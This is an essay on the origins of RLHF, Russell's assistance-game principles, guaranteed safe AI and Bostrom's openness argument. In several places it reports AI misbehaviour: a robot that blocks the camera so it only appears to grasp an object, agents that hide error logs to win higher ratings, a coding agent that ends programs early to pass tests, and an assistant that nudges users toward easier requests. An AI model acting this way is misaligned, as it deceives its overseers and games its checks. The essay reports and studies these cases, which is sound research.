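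Other researchers had already trained agents on this kind of judgment. In Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER system (2008), a person praised or criticized an agent as it acted, and the agent learned to predict those signals. Riad Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) instead asked people to compare complete runs. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) used comparisons of short segments, but tested their method only with simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm takes "the same basic approach" as Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's.

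The main contribution of Christiano and colleagues was scale. Akrour's group had worked on small problems in which the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. Christiano's group used neural networks and asked people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks with a known reward, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on that reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

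The researchers also found that they had to keep collecting human feedback during training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies were almost endless.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They took the penalty for drifting from the original model from work on dialogue and music by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Their summarizing models learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of those in summaries of news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, probably because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy.

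In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their raters more closely and got much better summaries. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. But when the researchers optimized too hard against an early reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences. InstructGPT extended this procedure from summaries to instructions of all kinds.

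### What the papers cite

The four papers give credit as follows:

| Paper | Year | Main technical sources | Berkeley or Oxford work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Akrour's and Wilson's work on preferences | CIRL, inverse reinforcement learning, warnings by Bostrom and Russell |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | The 2017 paper, Jaques's penalty | None |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | The 2019 paper, research on ranking search results | Jeon, Milli and Dragan on other kinds of feedback |
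| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | The 2019 and 2020 papers | *Corrigibility*, *Superintelligence* |

The only citation of CIRL is in the 2017 paper's related-work section. Christiano and colleagues say there that their method could be seen as a special case of CIRL in which the human can act only by stating preferences. They don't use an algorithm or theorem from CIRL. Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2015 corrigibility paper as an example of alignment research that had been "rather abstract", in contrast to their own work on a product with customers.

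All three later papers also cite *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and others. InstructGPT's definition of alignment, acting in accordance with the user's intentions, comes from that agenda. The agenda cites *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a study led by Owain Evans of Oxford's FHI. Oxford researchers were therefore part of the discussion from which RLHF emerged, though this doesn't mean the method came from them.

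### The case for influence

The strongest evidence of influence concerns the researchers' motives. Christiano and colleagues begin by noting how hard it is to write a reward function for a task such as scrambling an egg, and cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an article by Russell for the concern that machines might pursue the wrong objectives. Stiennon and colleagues say that long-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their work. If Bostrom and Russell hadn't made those concerns prominent, these researchers might have worked on something else. But this influence comes from a book and a magazine article, and would have been possible without the theorems about assistance games.

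The two groups also shared people. Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of the CIRL paper, worked at both OpenAI and Berkeley around this time. Leike held a short fellowship at FHI before joining DeepMind. Christiano and colleagues thank Evans and Laurent Orseau, Armstrong's co-author on safe interruptibility, for reading a draft. They also cite a 2016 paper by Leike, Evans and others, on when an agent should accept a penalty to get information about its reward, as a possible way to choose better questions in future.

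Abbeel's best-documented contribution is trust region policy optimization, an algorithm he developed with John Schulman and others at Berkeley, which is unrelated to assistance games. The simulated robots of 2017 learned through this algorithm, and Schulman later led the work on PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Berkeley's research on reinforcement learning therefore helped make RLHF possible, but most of the credit belongs to work separate from the center's theory of safety.

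### The case against

The main reason to doubt that the theory was necessary is that, by 2014, researchers had already published methods that fitted a reward function to human comparisons and trained an agent on it. Ziegler's group was also not the only one to apply this approach to language. Around the same time, Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summarizer on a reward function fitted to human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. Because the 2017 paper was already public, their work doesn't show that RLHF would have appeared without OpenAI and DeepMind, but it suggests that someone else would soon have applied RLHF to text.

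Similar mathematics is weak evidence too. Inverse reward design and the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used, both make the probability of a choice grow exponentially with its reward. But Christiano and colleagues trace their formula to Bradley and Terry and to mid-century work on choice by the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. Two groups modeling imperfect choices could easily have picked the same standard formula independently.

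RLHF also leaves out most of what was new in CIRL, especially a human player with a reason to teach. InstructGPT's raters were paid contractors who guessed what a stranger had meant by a prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not human values in general.

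RLHF also mostly removes the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants. The reward model normally gives each answer a single number, and the language model maximizes that number. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and used their disagreements to choose which clips to show people. But they averaged the models' scores to get the reward, so the agent had no reason to be cautious where the models disagreed. Choosing clips by disagreement also worsened results on some tasks.

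Raters can favor answers that sound uncertain. InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a simple answer, and its developers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility. A model trained this way may learn to write "it depends" without working out whether asking a question would help its user.

Christiano's own account also suggests that he was pursuing an alternative to the theory. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he describes human evaluation of an AI's actions as part of the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and contrasts it with attempts to formally define human utility, corrigibility or low impact. His recollection may omit some influences, but it is consistent with the citations.

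The evidence suggests that RLHF would have had much the same design without CIRL. It might have arrived later if fewer people had been worried about AI risk, but no record shows how much later. CIRL and RLHF are better described as two responses to the same problem, with some shared origins. Fern, for example, worked on both the hidden-goal model that preceded CIRL and the segment comparisons that preceded RLHF.

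### Learning first and acting later

The theory more clearly influenced how researchers came to understand RLHF's weaknesses. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, compared assistance games with methods that first learn a reward function and then act on it.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. She is busy and can't answer questions yet. A robot that must settle on a reward function before it acts can only wait or guess. An assistant can make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when she is free. In another example, the assistant asks what to do with wormy apples only if it finds some. The paper proves that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game restricted so that the human only communicates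 and all communication comes before the robot acts.

The kitchens in these examples are tiny, and a real assistance game is far harder to solve. But the criticism applies directly to InstructGPT, because each training episode ended after a single answer. The model couldn't earn extra reward for a question that would only help later in the conversation. Developers can partly fix this by having people judge whole conversations. That would still be RLHF, but it would be closer to assistance because the model could learn to ask first and act on the reply.

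### Raters who can't see everything

An early simulated robot from the 2017 project illustrates another weakness. OpenAI reported that the robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object in the video the raters were judging.

Leon Lang and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, analyzed this kind of failure in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Their central example is an AI agent that installs software while the human sees only a log. Suppose the installation works half the time and is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. A rater who sees an error gives a score of 0. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked and gives 0.9.

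| Agent | Installations that work | Logs that look clean | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Hides error messages | 50% | 100% | 0.9 |

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism comes from the paper. Training favors the agent that hides its errors, although neither agent does better work. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent wastes effort making good work visible, for example by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. They prove that under certain conditions RLHF must produce at least one of these problems.

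An obvious remedy is to interpret the rater's choices using a model of what she can see. The paper shows that this only sometimes recovers the true reward. If two outcomes always produce the same log, her comparisons can never show which she would prefer. The result closely parallels the partially observable off-switch game, which Russell and others at the Berkeley center published the same year, and in which a person's feedback is also limited by what she can see.

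### Raters who want different things

RLHF also usually combines the judgments of many people without recording why they differ. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's circumstances or which of several instructions the rater was following.

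Suppose a recipe assistant can either mention that a dish contains nuts or leave this out. Nine in ten raters find the warning slightly annoying and lose 1 point each. The tenth has an allergy and gains 50 points. On average, the warning is worth (50 − 9)/10 = 4.1 points. But the comparison data record only which answer each rater chose, not how much it mattered to them. Since 90% choose the answer without the warning, a Bradley–Terry model scores that answer about 2.2 points higher.

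Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This may be a reasonable rule, but most developers never deliberately chose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of scores for each answer, rather than a single number. A wide range for the nut warning would show that raters disagree, and a cautious system could then avoid answers that some people would rate very badly. In tests on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, this caution reduced the reward model's tendency to favor harmful answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

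This brings back the uncertainty that RLHF had dropped. It resembles the earlier theory and also descends from it through Hadfield-Menell. Its advantage over the ensembles discussed earlier is that it captures disagreement between people, not just between networks. More data can make five networks agree about the average rater, but it won't remove real differences between raters, such as one having a nut allergy.

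### Which problems better feedback could fix

Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, brought many of these criticisms together in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They separate problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy, and consider which ones developers could solve within RLHF. Better pay and checking can reduce careless rating, for instance. But people can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, and a single reward function can't represent everyone in a society whose members disagree. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers need other safeguards alongside RLHF.

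An incident in Ziegler's project shows why safeguards outside the learned reward matter. A programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward but also kept the text fluent. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Carey's 2017 objection to the off-switch game had also used a reversed sign, which made a robot ignore its owner's wishes. Ziegler and colleagues drew a similar lesson and suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that lets Toyota workers stop the production line.

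### Training after InstructGPT

Later methods changed or removed several parts of RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), for example, removed the separate reward model. The best policy multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(r/β), so the reward that would have produced a change in probability can be calculated from that change. The method puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly so that the formula predicts people's choices. It matched or beat ordinary RLHF on summaries and short dialogues and was much simpler to run. It still relied on the same human comparisons, so the errors and disagreements hidden in them remained a problem.

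Other developers replaced many of the human raters with language models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare answers according to written principles, and used its choices to train a model to be harmless. People still provided the comparisons for helpfulness. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) instructs the judging model to consider one principle at a time and ignore an answer's other merits. This makes it easier to see which principle produced a score, but someone still has to write the principles and decide how to weigh them.

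For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use rewards that a computer can check. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model (2025) learned from rules that checked its final answers and their format. During training, its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because the language model might have exploited the reward model's errors. However, it used reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness in the later R1.

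With automatic checks, the designer is again writing the reward by hand, which is the situation inverse reward design was meant for. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a coding agent that learned to end a program early so that it got credit without running all the tests. The tests were a good guide to what the designers wanted only as long as the agent ran them. Standard training on automatic checks rewards the agent for passing a test, whereas a system based on inverse reward design would treat the pass as evidence of success and assess whether the designers had foreseen this way of passing.

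Designers also convey some of what they mean through written constitutions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives reasons for many of its instructions, which could help a model apply them in situations the writers didn't foresee. Inverse reward design had a similar aim, but people commonly explain rules when training new employees, so the similarity isn't evidence of influence. The constitution differs from the Berkeley theory on human oversight. In the off-switch game, the robot defers only because it is uncertain about its own judgment, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining oversight and says this priority shouldn't depend on such uncertainty.

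## Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines

Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), turned the Berkeley work on assistance games into three principles for people who design AI:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it doesn't know for certain what people prefer.
3. Human behavior is the "ultimate source" of whatever it learns about them.

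Russell uses "preferences" for everything a person might care about, however far in the future, including other people's lives. He uses "behavior" just as broadly, and in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) it includes commands, permissions and inaction, along with the artifacts and social structures people have made. His earlier wording differed, and the slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) referred to human "values" and called behavior the "best source" of information about them.

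The principles were meant to replace what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which designers choose an objective and the machine pursues it. Control engineers likewise minimize a cost function, and economists maximize welfare. In the slides for another talk, Russell (2019) traced the mistake to AI researchers applying a definition of human intelligence to machines. Under that definition, people are intelligent insofar as their actions tend to achieve their objectives. Russell instead wants machines whose actions tend to achieve people's objectives. The standard model remains as a special case for tasks such as chess, where a designer can state the whole objective.

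### What "provably beneficial" means

Russell calls machines of this kind "provably beneficial". The proof would be a theorem about a specified design under stated assumptions. King (2020), reporting on one of Russell's talks, describes the three principles as informal, so proving anything from them first requires turning them into a mathematical model, the assistance game.

The theorem closest to the slogan is that a robot solving an assistance game has nonnegative value to the human, given certain assumptions about its starting beliefs. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to rearrange its owner's kitchen. Rearranging it is worth 4 to her if she likes the change and −6 if she doesn't, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance she will like it. The expected value is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, so the robot goes ahead. If the chance were 50%, the expected value would be −1 and the robot would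 leave the kitchen alone. Since the robot can always do nothing, it does no harm on average.

But three times in ten she comes home to a kitchen she hates, and if the robot is 70% confident when its evidence justifies only 50%, it also makes her worse off on average. The public version of the claim in *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, Northeastern University's report on a talk by Russell, is much stronger. It describes the goal as programming that guarantees machines will benefit humans. Benavoli and colleagues, who adopt the three principles in their version of the off-switch game, more cautiously note that designing a robot to follow the principles doesn't guarantee that people will be able to control it.

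### One machine and many people

The first principle refers to human preferences in general, but the original cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game it rests on has only one human. Russell suggests in the book that a machine could in principle learn a separate preference model for each person on Earth. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison replies in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that an agent he described in 2012 already did this in principle, though it had to finish learning before it acted. So at least this part of the proposal didn't depend on the Berkeley center.

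Learning everyone's preferences leaves open how to combine them. The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that the machine and every person maximize expected utility, that they all agree about the probabilities, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

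U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi argued for equal weights, since a person who didn't know whose life they would lead would count every life equally. But equal weights are only meaningful if people's utilities share a scale. If Alice gains 3 points when the household robot plays music and Bob gains 2 when it doesn't, the robot should play music. If Bob's preferences are instead measured in units half as large, his 2 becomes a 4 and the robot should switch the music off, although Bob would make the same choices on either scale.

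Andrew Critch, Russell and Nishant Desai published a stranger result in 2018, for people who don't share the same beliefs. UC Berkeley taught it in the final lecture of its spring 2021 AI course. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. They share a robot that will bake one cake, worth 10 to whoever chose the recipe and nothing to the other. If the robot tosses a coin, each expects 5. If it is programmed to bake Alice's cake when it rains and Bob's when it doesn't, each expects 8. Both prefer the second arrangement because both think they are right about the weather. In general, if a policy can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another, it has to give more weight over time to the people whose predictions come true.

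It's not obvious that a machine should care more about Alice because she is better at forecasting. In his 2022 essay, Russell lists how to combine people's preferences as an open problem, along with how to handle evil people and preferences that can't all be satisfied, such as wanting a bigger house than one's neighbor. Leaving these questions open is fair for a research program, but it means the first principle doesn't yet specify an objective for any machine that affects more than one person.

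### How much the uncertainty does

The second principle has the best-known support, the off-switch theorem, whose simplified popular version is that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off. Russell explains in the 2022 essay why uncertainty isn't enough. If no further evidence can arrive, a machine can replace its uncertainty with the average of the possible objectives and behave in exactly the same way, as the lava-crossing robot did. In his account, the new model differs from the old one in that the machine keeps getting information from people about their preferences while it is running.

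Critics reply that this flow eventually runs out, the objection from fully updated deference. In the book, Russell requires the machine to give every logically possible preference some probability, however small, so that it never rules out the true one. This helps, but slowly. If the machine starts by giving the truth a one-in-a-billion chance, and each observation is twice as likely under the truth as under the alternative it considers most likely, it needs about 30 observations to reach even odds. It could do a lot of damage before then. Since no computer can work through every logically possible preference, a real machine would have to use a shorter list.

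Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) observed that the rooms people live in already reflect their preferences. If there is an intact vase in the middle of a busy hallway, people have probably been walking around it, so a robot that has no prior information about vases has some reason not to knock it over. Russell cites this work to support his claim that a robot in an assistance game will generally be "minimally invasive" where it doesn't know what people value. The impact measures from Oxford are meant to produce similar behavior, but through an explicit penalty.

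### Learning from people who make mistakes

The third principle builds on inverse reinforcement learning and its later extension from demonstrations to almost anything people do. One advantage of treating behavior as evidence is that a machine has no incentive to produce its own reward signals. Russell (2017) argued in workshop slides that the reward signal in ordinary training is a human action that gives the machine information, not the reward itself. A machine gains by pressing the thumbs-up button itself if the thumbs-up is the reward, but not if it is evidence of what someone wants, because the machine learns nothing from its own press.

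People often act against their own preferences, which makes those preferences difficult to infer from behavior. The same slides describe humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". Russell's standard example is a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumes perfect play has to conclude that she wanted to lose. Suppose instead that the machine starts out 99% sure that she wants to win, and assigns a 90% chance that a player who wants to lose would make this move. If it assigns a 5% chance that a player who wants to win would make the same move by mistake, the probability that she wanted to lose rises only from 1% to about 15%.

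To get this right, the machine needs a reliable estimate of how often people blunder, and it can't get one from behavior alone. In the common model of human error, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The model's predictions stay the same if β and U both change sign. Someone who likes coffee and usually chooses sensibly therefore behaves exactly like someone who hates coffee and usually chooses the worst option. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias toward simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. They recommend assuming that people do roughly as well as their limited time and attention allow, which rules out people who usually choose the worst option.

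Russell accepts that a theory of beneficial AI can't assume rational humans, and says the machine has to model how people actually think, including their habit of breaking large goals into smaller ones. He does assume that an adult who could watch two detailed films of possible future lives would be able to say which she preferred, or that she had no preference. If the aim is only to avoid catastrophe, he needs to assume only that people can recognize a catastrophic future when it is described in detail.

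Some preferences are inconsistent. Russell imagines someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza the robot brings, she would prefer a different one. He says the robot can satisfy only the consistent part of her preferences, which here is that she would rather have some pizza than none.

### Preferences that change

A machine might also change what people want. In a 2020 lecture, Russell gave the example of social media algorithms that maximize clicks. Such an algorithm can learn what people like, but it can also modify people so that their clicks become easier to predict. In his 2022 essay, he admitted that a machine built on the new principles might do something similar, gradually molding a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He also asked whether the machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of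 2035, or some average of the two.

The existing theorems don't cover changing preferences, since the human's reward parameters are fixed in the original game. The restriction extends beyond that game. Russell explains in *Human Compatible* that adding up rewards over time normally relies on an assumption called stationarity, which rules out changes of preference. Under stationarity, if two futures begin with the same event, a person who prefers the first future still prefers it after the event has happened.

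Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show how the problem could arise in an assistant whose reward depends on its current instructions. Suppose it earns 0.9 points for handling an easy request and 0.4 for a hard one. Ten hard requests earn it 4 points, but if it uses its first reply to persuade the user to make easy requests, it earns 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5. They suggest extending Thornley's work on shutdown so that the assistant has preferences only between courses of events with the same sequence of instructions. It would then have no reason to influence what the user asks for. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

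A simpler answer would be to serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. That works when she has changed her mind because she learned something, but not when she has taken up a new way of life or lowered her hopes to fit bad circumstances, because then neither her old preferences nor her new ones are better informed. Russell leaves this problem open too.

### Whether preferences are the right target

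Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that machines shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences at all. They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and break it into four claims: people approximately maximize a utility function; rational agents maximize expected utility; aligning a machine with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. The last two claims are close to Russell's first principle, and his proposal that machines learn preferences from behavior relies on a version of the first claim.

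They argue in part that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons. Russell's very broad definition of preferences answers part of this objection. If a woman wants her town to treat people equally because she believes in justice, that want is still one of her preferences under his definition.

The harder disagreement is over whether people always have preferences between the options they face. Someone choosing between life as a village doctor and life as a musician abroad may not prefer either. She may not be indifferent either, since a slightly higher salary for the doctor may not sway her. Russell's test with the two films allows only preference or indifference. A reward function has to give each life a number, so a robot that learns her reward function will end up with a ranking she doesn't have, and may steer her accordingly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues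 think a good assistant would help her understand the choice and then leave it to her.

This suggests that "maximize the realization of human preferences" is the wrong instruction when there is nothing definite to maximize, but it doesn't invalidate the whole framework. Benavoli and colleagues extend their analysis to people with several utility functions at once. They discard an option only if some alternative beats it on every function, so more than one option can remain.

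Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with norms that suit a system's role. For a general assistant, these would include not presuming to know what users want, respecting their right to make hard choices, and refusing to harm others on their behalf. In one hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories, so adding up their preferences favors building it. A fair set of norms might instead give the copyright holders a veto.

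They also argue that developers already work this way without saying so. The raters who train chat assistants are usually judging how well an answer follows the instructions or avoids harm, not reporting what they want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard. This account describes the practice well and explains why calling the result "human preferences" is misleading.

The proposal rejects the first principle but keeps most of the other two, since a good assistant would still be uncertain about its user and learn from her. Its weak point is how the norms are chosen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, which seems no easier than deciding whose preferences count. Their critique has not displaced preference-based alignment, which *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still calls the dominant technical paradigm. That paper takes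 up their argument and criticizes current methods for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging.

### Public reach and technical use

The book reached a wide audience and got mostly good reviews, but two of the critical ones challenged its premise. Russell imagines a machine that reduces the acidity of the oceans in a way that suffocates humanity. David Leslie, reviewing the book in *Nature*, struggled to see any intelligence in such a machine, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and values. The coding agents that learned to skip their tests are some evidence for Russell, because they were skilled enough to find the loophole and still used it. The book also drew attention from safety researchers, including Rohin Shah, who devoted a special issue of his Alignment Newsletter to it.

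Russell also reached students directly through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, which the publisher of *Human Compatible* says more than 1,300 universities use. The first three editions assumed that designers give the machine its objective. The fourth, published in 2020, drops this assumption and allows for machines that are uncertain about what people want. In 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series on British radio. *Prospect* reported that he used them to take up the question in *Human Compatible* of how to develop AI safely.

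In July 2023, Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee. His recommendations included a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. A legislator could support both without knowing about the three principles, so the testimony is better evidence of Russell's influence than of the influence of his principles.

Technical use of the principles is much narrower. Benavoli and colleagues explicitly build on them, as do researchers who work on assistance games. But in 2022, two years after the new edition of the textbook, Russell wrote that researchers still needed to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and every other area of AI without assuming that the objective is known.

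### Systems that learn from text

In *Human Compatible*, Russell didn't foresee that the first widely used general assistants would come from training on huge amounts of text. In his 2022 essay, he granted that GPT-3 had "intriguing abilities" but called such systems' understanding of language brittle and often parrot-like. He expected the field to move over the following decade from relying on deep learning alone toward systems built from separate parts with clear meanings in logic and probability. So far, the leading general-purpose systems have instead relied more heavily on deep learning.

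The proofs relevant to Russell's principles concern a machine with an explicit belief about what people want and a procedure for acting on that belief. A language model's first stage of training includes neither, because it trains the model to predict the next word.

The third principle fits language models best, since text is a vast record of human behavior and a model trained on it learns a great deal about what people care about. But the model is trained to reproduce the text, not to treat it as evidence of what the writer wants. A robot that watches its owner drink coffee and ends up wanting coffee for itself has the same problem. A model that imitates people who argue, sell and protect their jobs may learn to do these things for itself.

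The second principle fits less well. A chat assistant can write that it isn't sure what its user means, and can ask. But experiments with REVOIR, in which longer reasoning generally led models to ask fewer questions, suggest that a model's uncertainty often doesn't control what it does. Later training can push a model toward behavior the principles recommend, but the theorems still don't apply to it, because nobody has shown that the trained network is solving an assistance game.

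### Guaranteed safe AI

If no theorem covers today's systems, one response is to demand a different kind of guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell wrote with Bengio and many others, describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, for example by proving an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

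For a delivery robot, the specification might be that it must not hit anyone, and the verifier might prove that the chance of it hitting someone is below one in a million per year. The proof depends on a model of how pedestrians move. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, such as children running out from behind parked vans, the proof supports an overall limit of only about 1%, ten thousand times the proven figure. A stricter proof would hardly lower this limit, because almost all the remaining risk comes from possible errors in the model.

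The paper partly addresses the objection. It says the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. It also allows several models, or a probability distribution over them, and notes that the model needn't describe the whole world. This is reasonable for a delivery robot or a control system with a narrow job. For an assistant that can write to anyone about anything, the relevant effects include what its readers will do next, and nobody has a model of readers' behavior that could support a proof.

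The approach shares the goal of "provably beneficial" AI but changes what must be proved. An assistance-game robot is supposed to learn what people want, whereas here someone specifies what the system must avoid, which brings back the risk of leaving something out. The definition reduces this risk by allowing a distribution over specifications. A list of forbidden outcomes is also far shorter than a full account of human preferences, and it requires only Russell's weaker assumption, that people can recognize a catastrophe.

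Russell's public position has shifted toward requiring safety before development continues. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The prohibition would apply whether or not anyone uses his three principles, which describe how to build a safe machine.

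### Model constitutions

Developers now publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and these partly overlap with the three principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should work out what users need instead of taking every request literally. OpenAI's Model Spec covers how its models should interpret unclear instructions and when they should ask. Like Russell's principles, both address how a machine should serve people whose wishes it doesn't fully know.

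| Principle | Nearest equivalent in the constitutions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences are the only objective | Being helpful to users | Safety, ethics and company rules can override what a user wants |
| The machine is uncertain about them | Interpreting requests with care and asking when necessary | Anthropic doesn't make support for oversight depend on uncertainty |
| Behavior is the ultimate source of information | Learning from the conversation | The developer also states many standards in advance |

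The differences in the first two rows are substantial. A machine with Russell's single objective would accept correction because doing so served that objective. Anthropic's separate priority on oversight directly addresses the worry that a machine will stop deferring once it has reached its own conclusion. The third difference is smaller than it looks, because Russell counts commands and artifacts as behavior, and a constitution is both.

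The documents are closer to the role-based norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, but developers can't have got the idea from their paper, which cites Anthropic's 2022 work on constitutional AI as an existing step in that direction. Asking about unclear requests and looking past their literal wording fit Russell's principles, but any employer might expect the same of a new assistant. Without a statement from the developers that they took these ideas from *Human Compatible* or the papers behind it, the similarity doesn't show that Russell's work influenced them.

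## Openness in AI development and policy for superintelligence

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how much AI developers should share and what governments should aim for if machines come to surpass people. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that sharing is mostly good for society in the short run, but that sharing code and scientific ideas could later leave the leading developer too little time to make a powerful AI safe. He had released a first version as a technical report in 2016, soon after OpenAI launched with openness as part of its identity.

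### What a laboratory can share

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean the prompt public release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, unless he says otherwise. But a laboratory can be open in some ways and closed in others, and he assesses each kind of openness separately.

| What the laboratory shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the short run, but may tighten the race when advanced AI is close |
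| Data | Much the same, though privacy matters more and many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Clearly good, if sharing them doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and favors projects with widely attractive goals |

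### The short-run case

Software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so giving them away lets more people use them. But a company that can't keep its discoveries to itself may invest less in making them. Bostrom finds the economic research on this inconclusive, since some incentives to innovate remain. For example, a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore can profit even if rivals copy the method, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He thinks that requiring every developer to be open could speed up or slow down progress, but that one laboratory sharing more of its basic research would probably speed it up.

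Bostrom expects faster AI progress to be beneficial in the short and medium term. Road accidents killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year when he was writing, and self-driving vehicles might prevent most of those deaths. He acknowledges the dangers of autonomous weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, and would make an exception to openness for weapons code. But a hospital and a secret police force can use the same general learning algorithm, so a laboratory that publishes basic research can't limit it to good uses.

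### How openness narrows the lead

The long-run argument has five steps:

1. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them come close to the frontier.
2. Making an advanced AI safe may require work that can start only when the rest of the system is finished, or may make the system less capable.
3. A developer with close rivals can't stop for that work, or accept a weaker system, without giving up its lead.
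4. If there are many close rivals, at least one of them will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.
5. A superintelligent AI without adequate safeguards could cause an existential catastrophe.

Suppose the safety work takes six months. A developer that is 12 months ahead can do all of it and still launch six months before anyone else. If the developer is two months ahead, a rival catches up while the developer still has four months of safety work left. The developer can then launch before finishing that work or let the rival go first, and the rival may not have begun its own safety work.

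Restraint is harder with more rivals. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them wait is 81% with two rivals but only 35% with ten.

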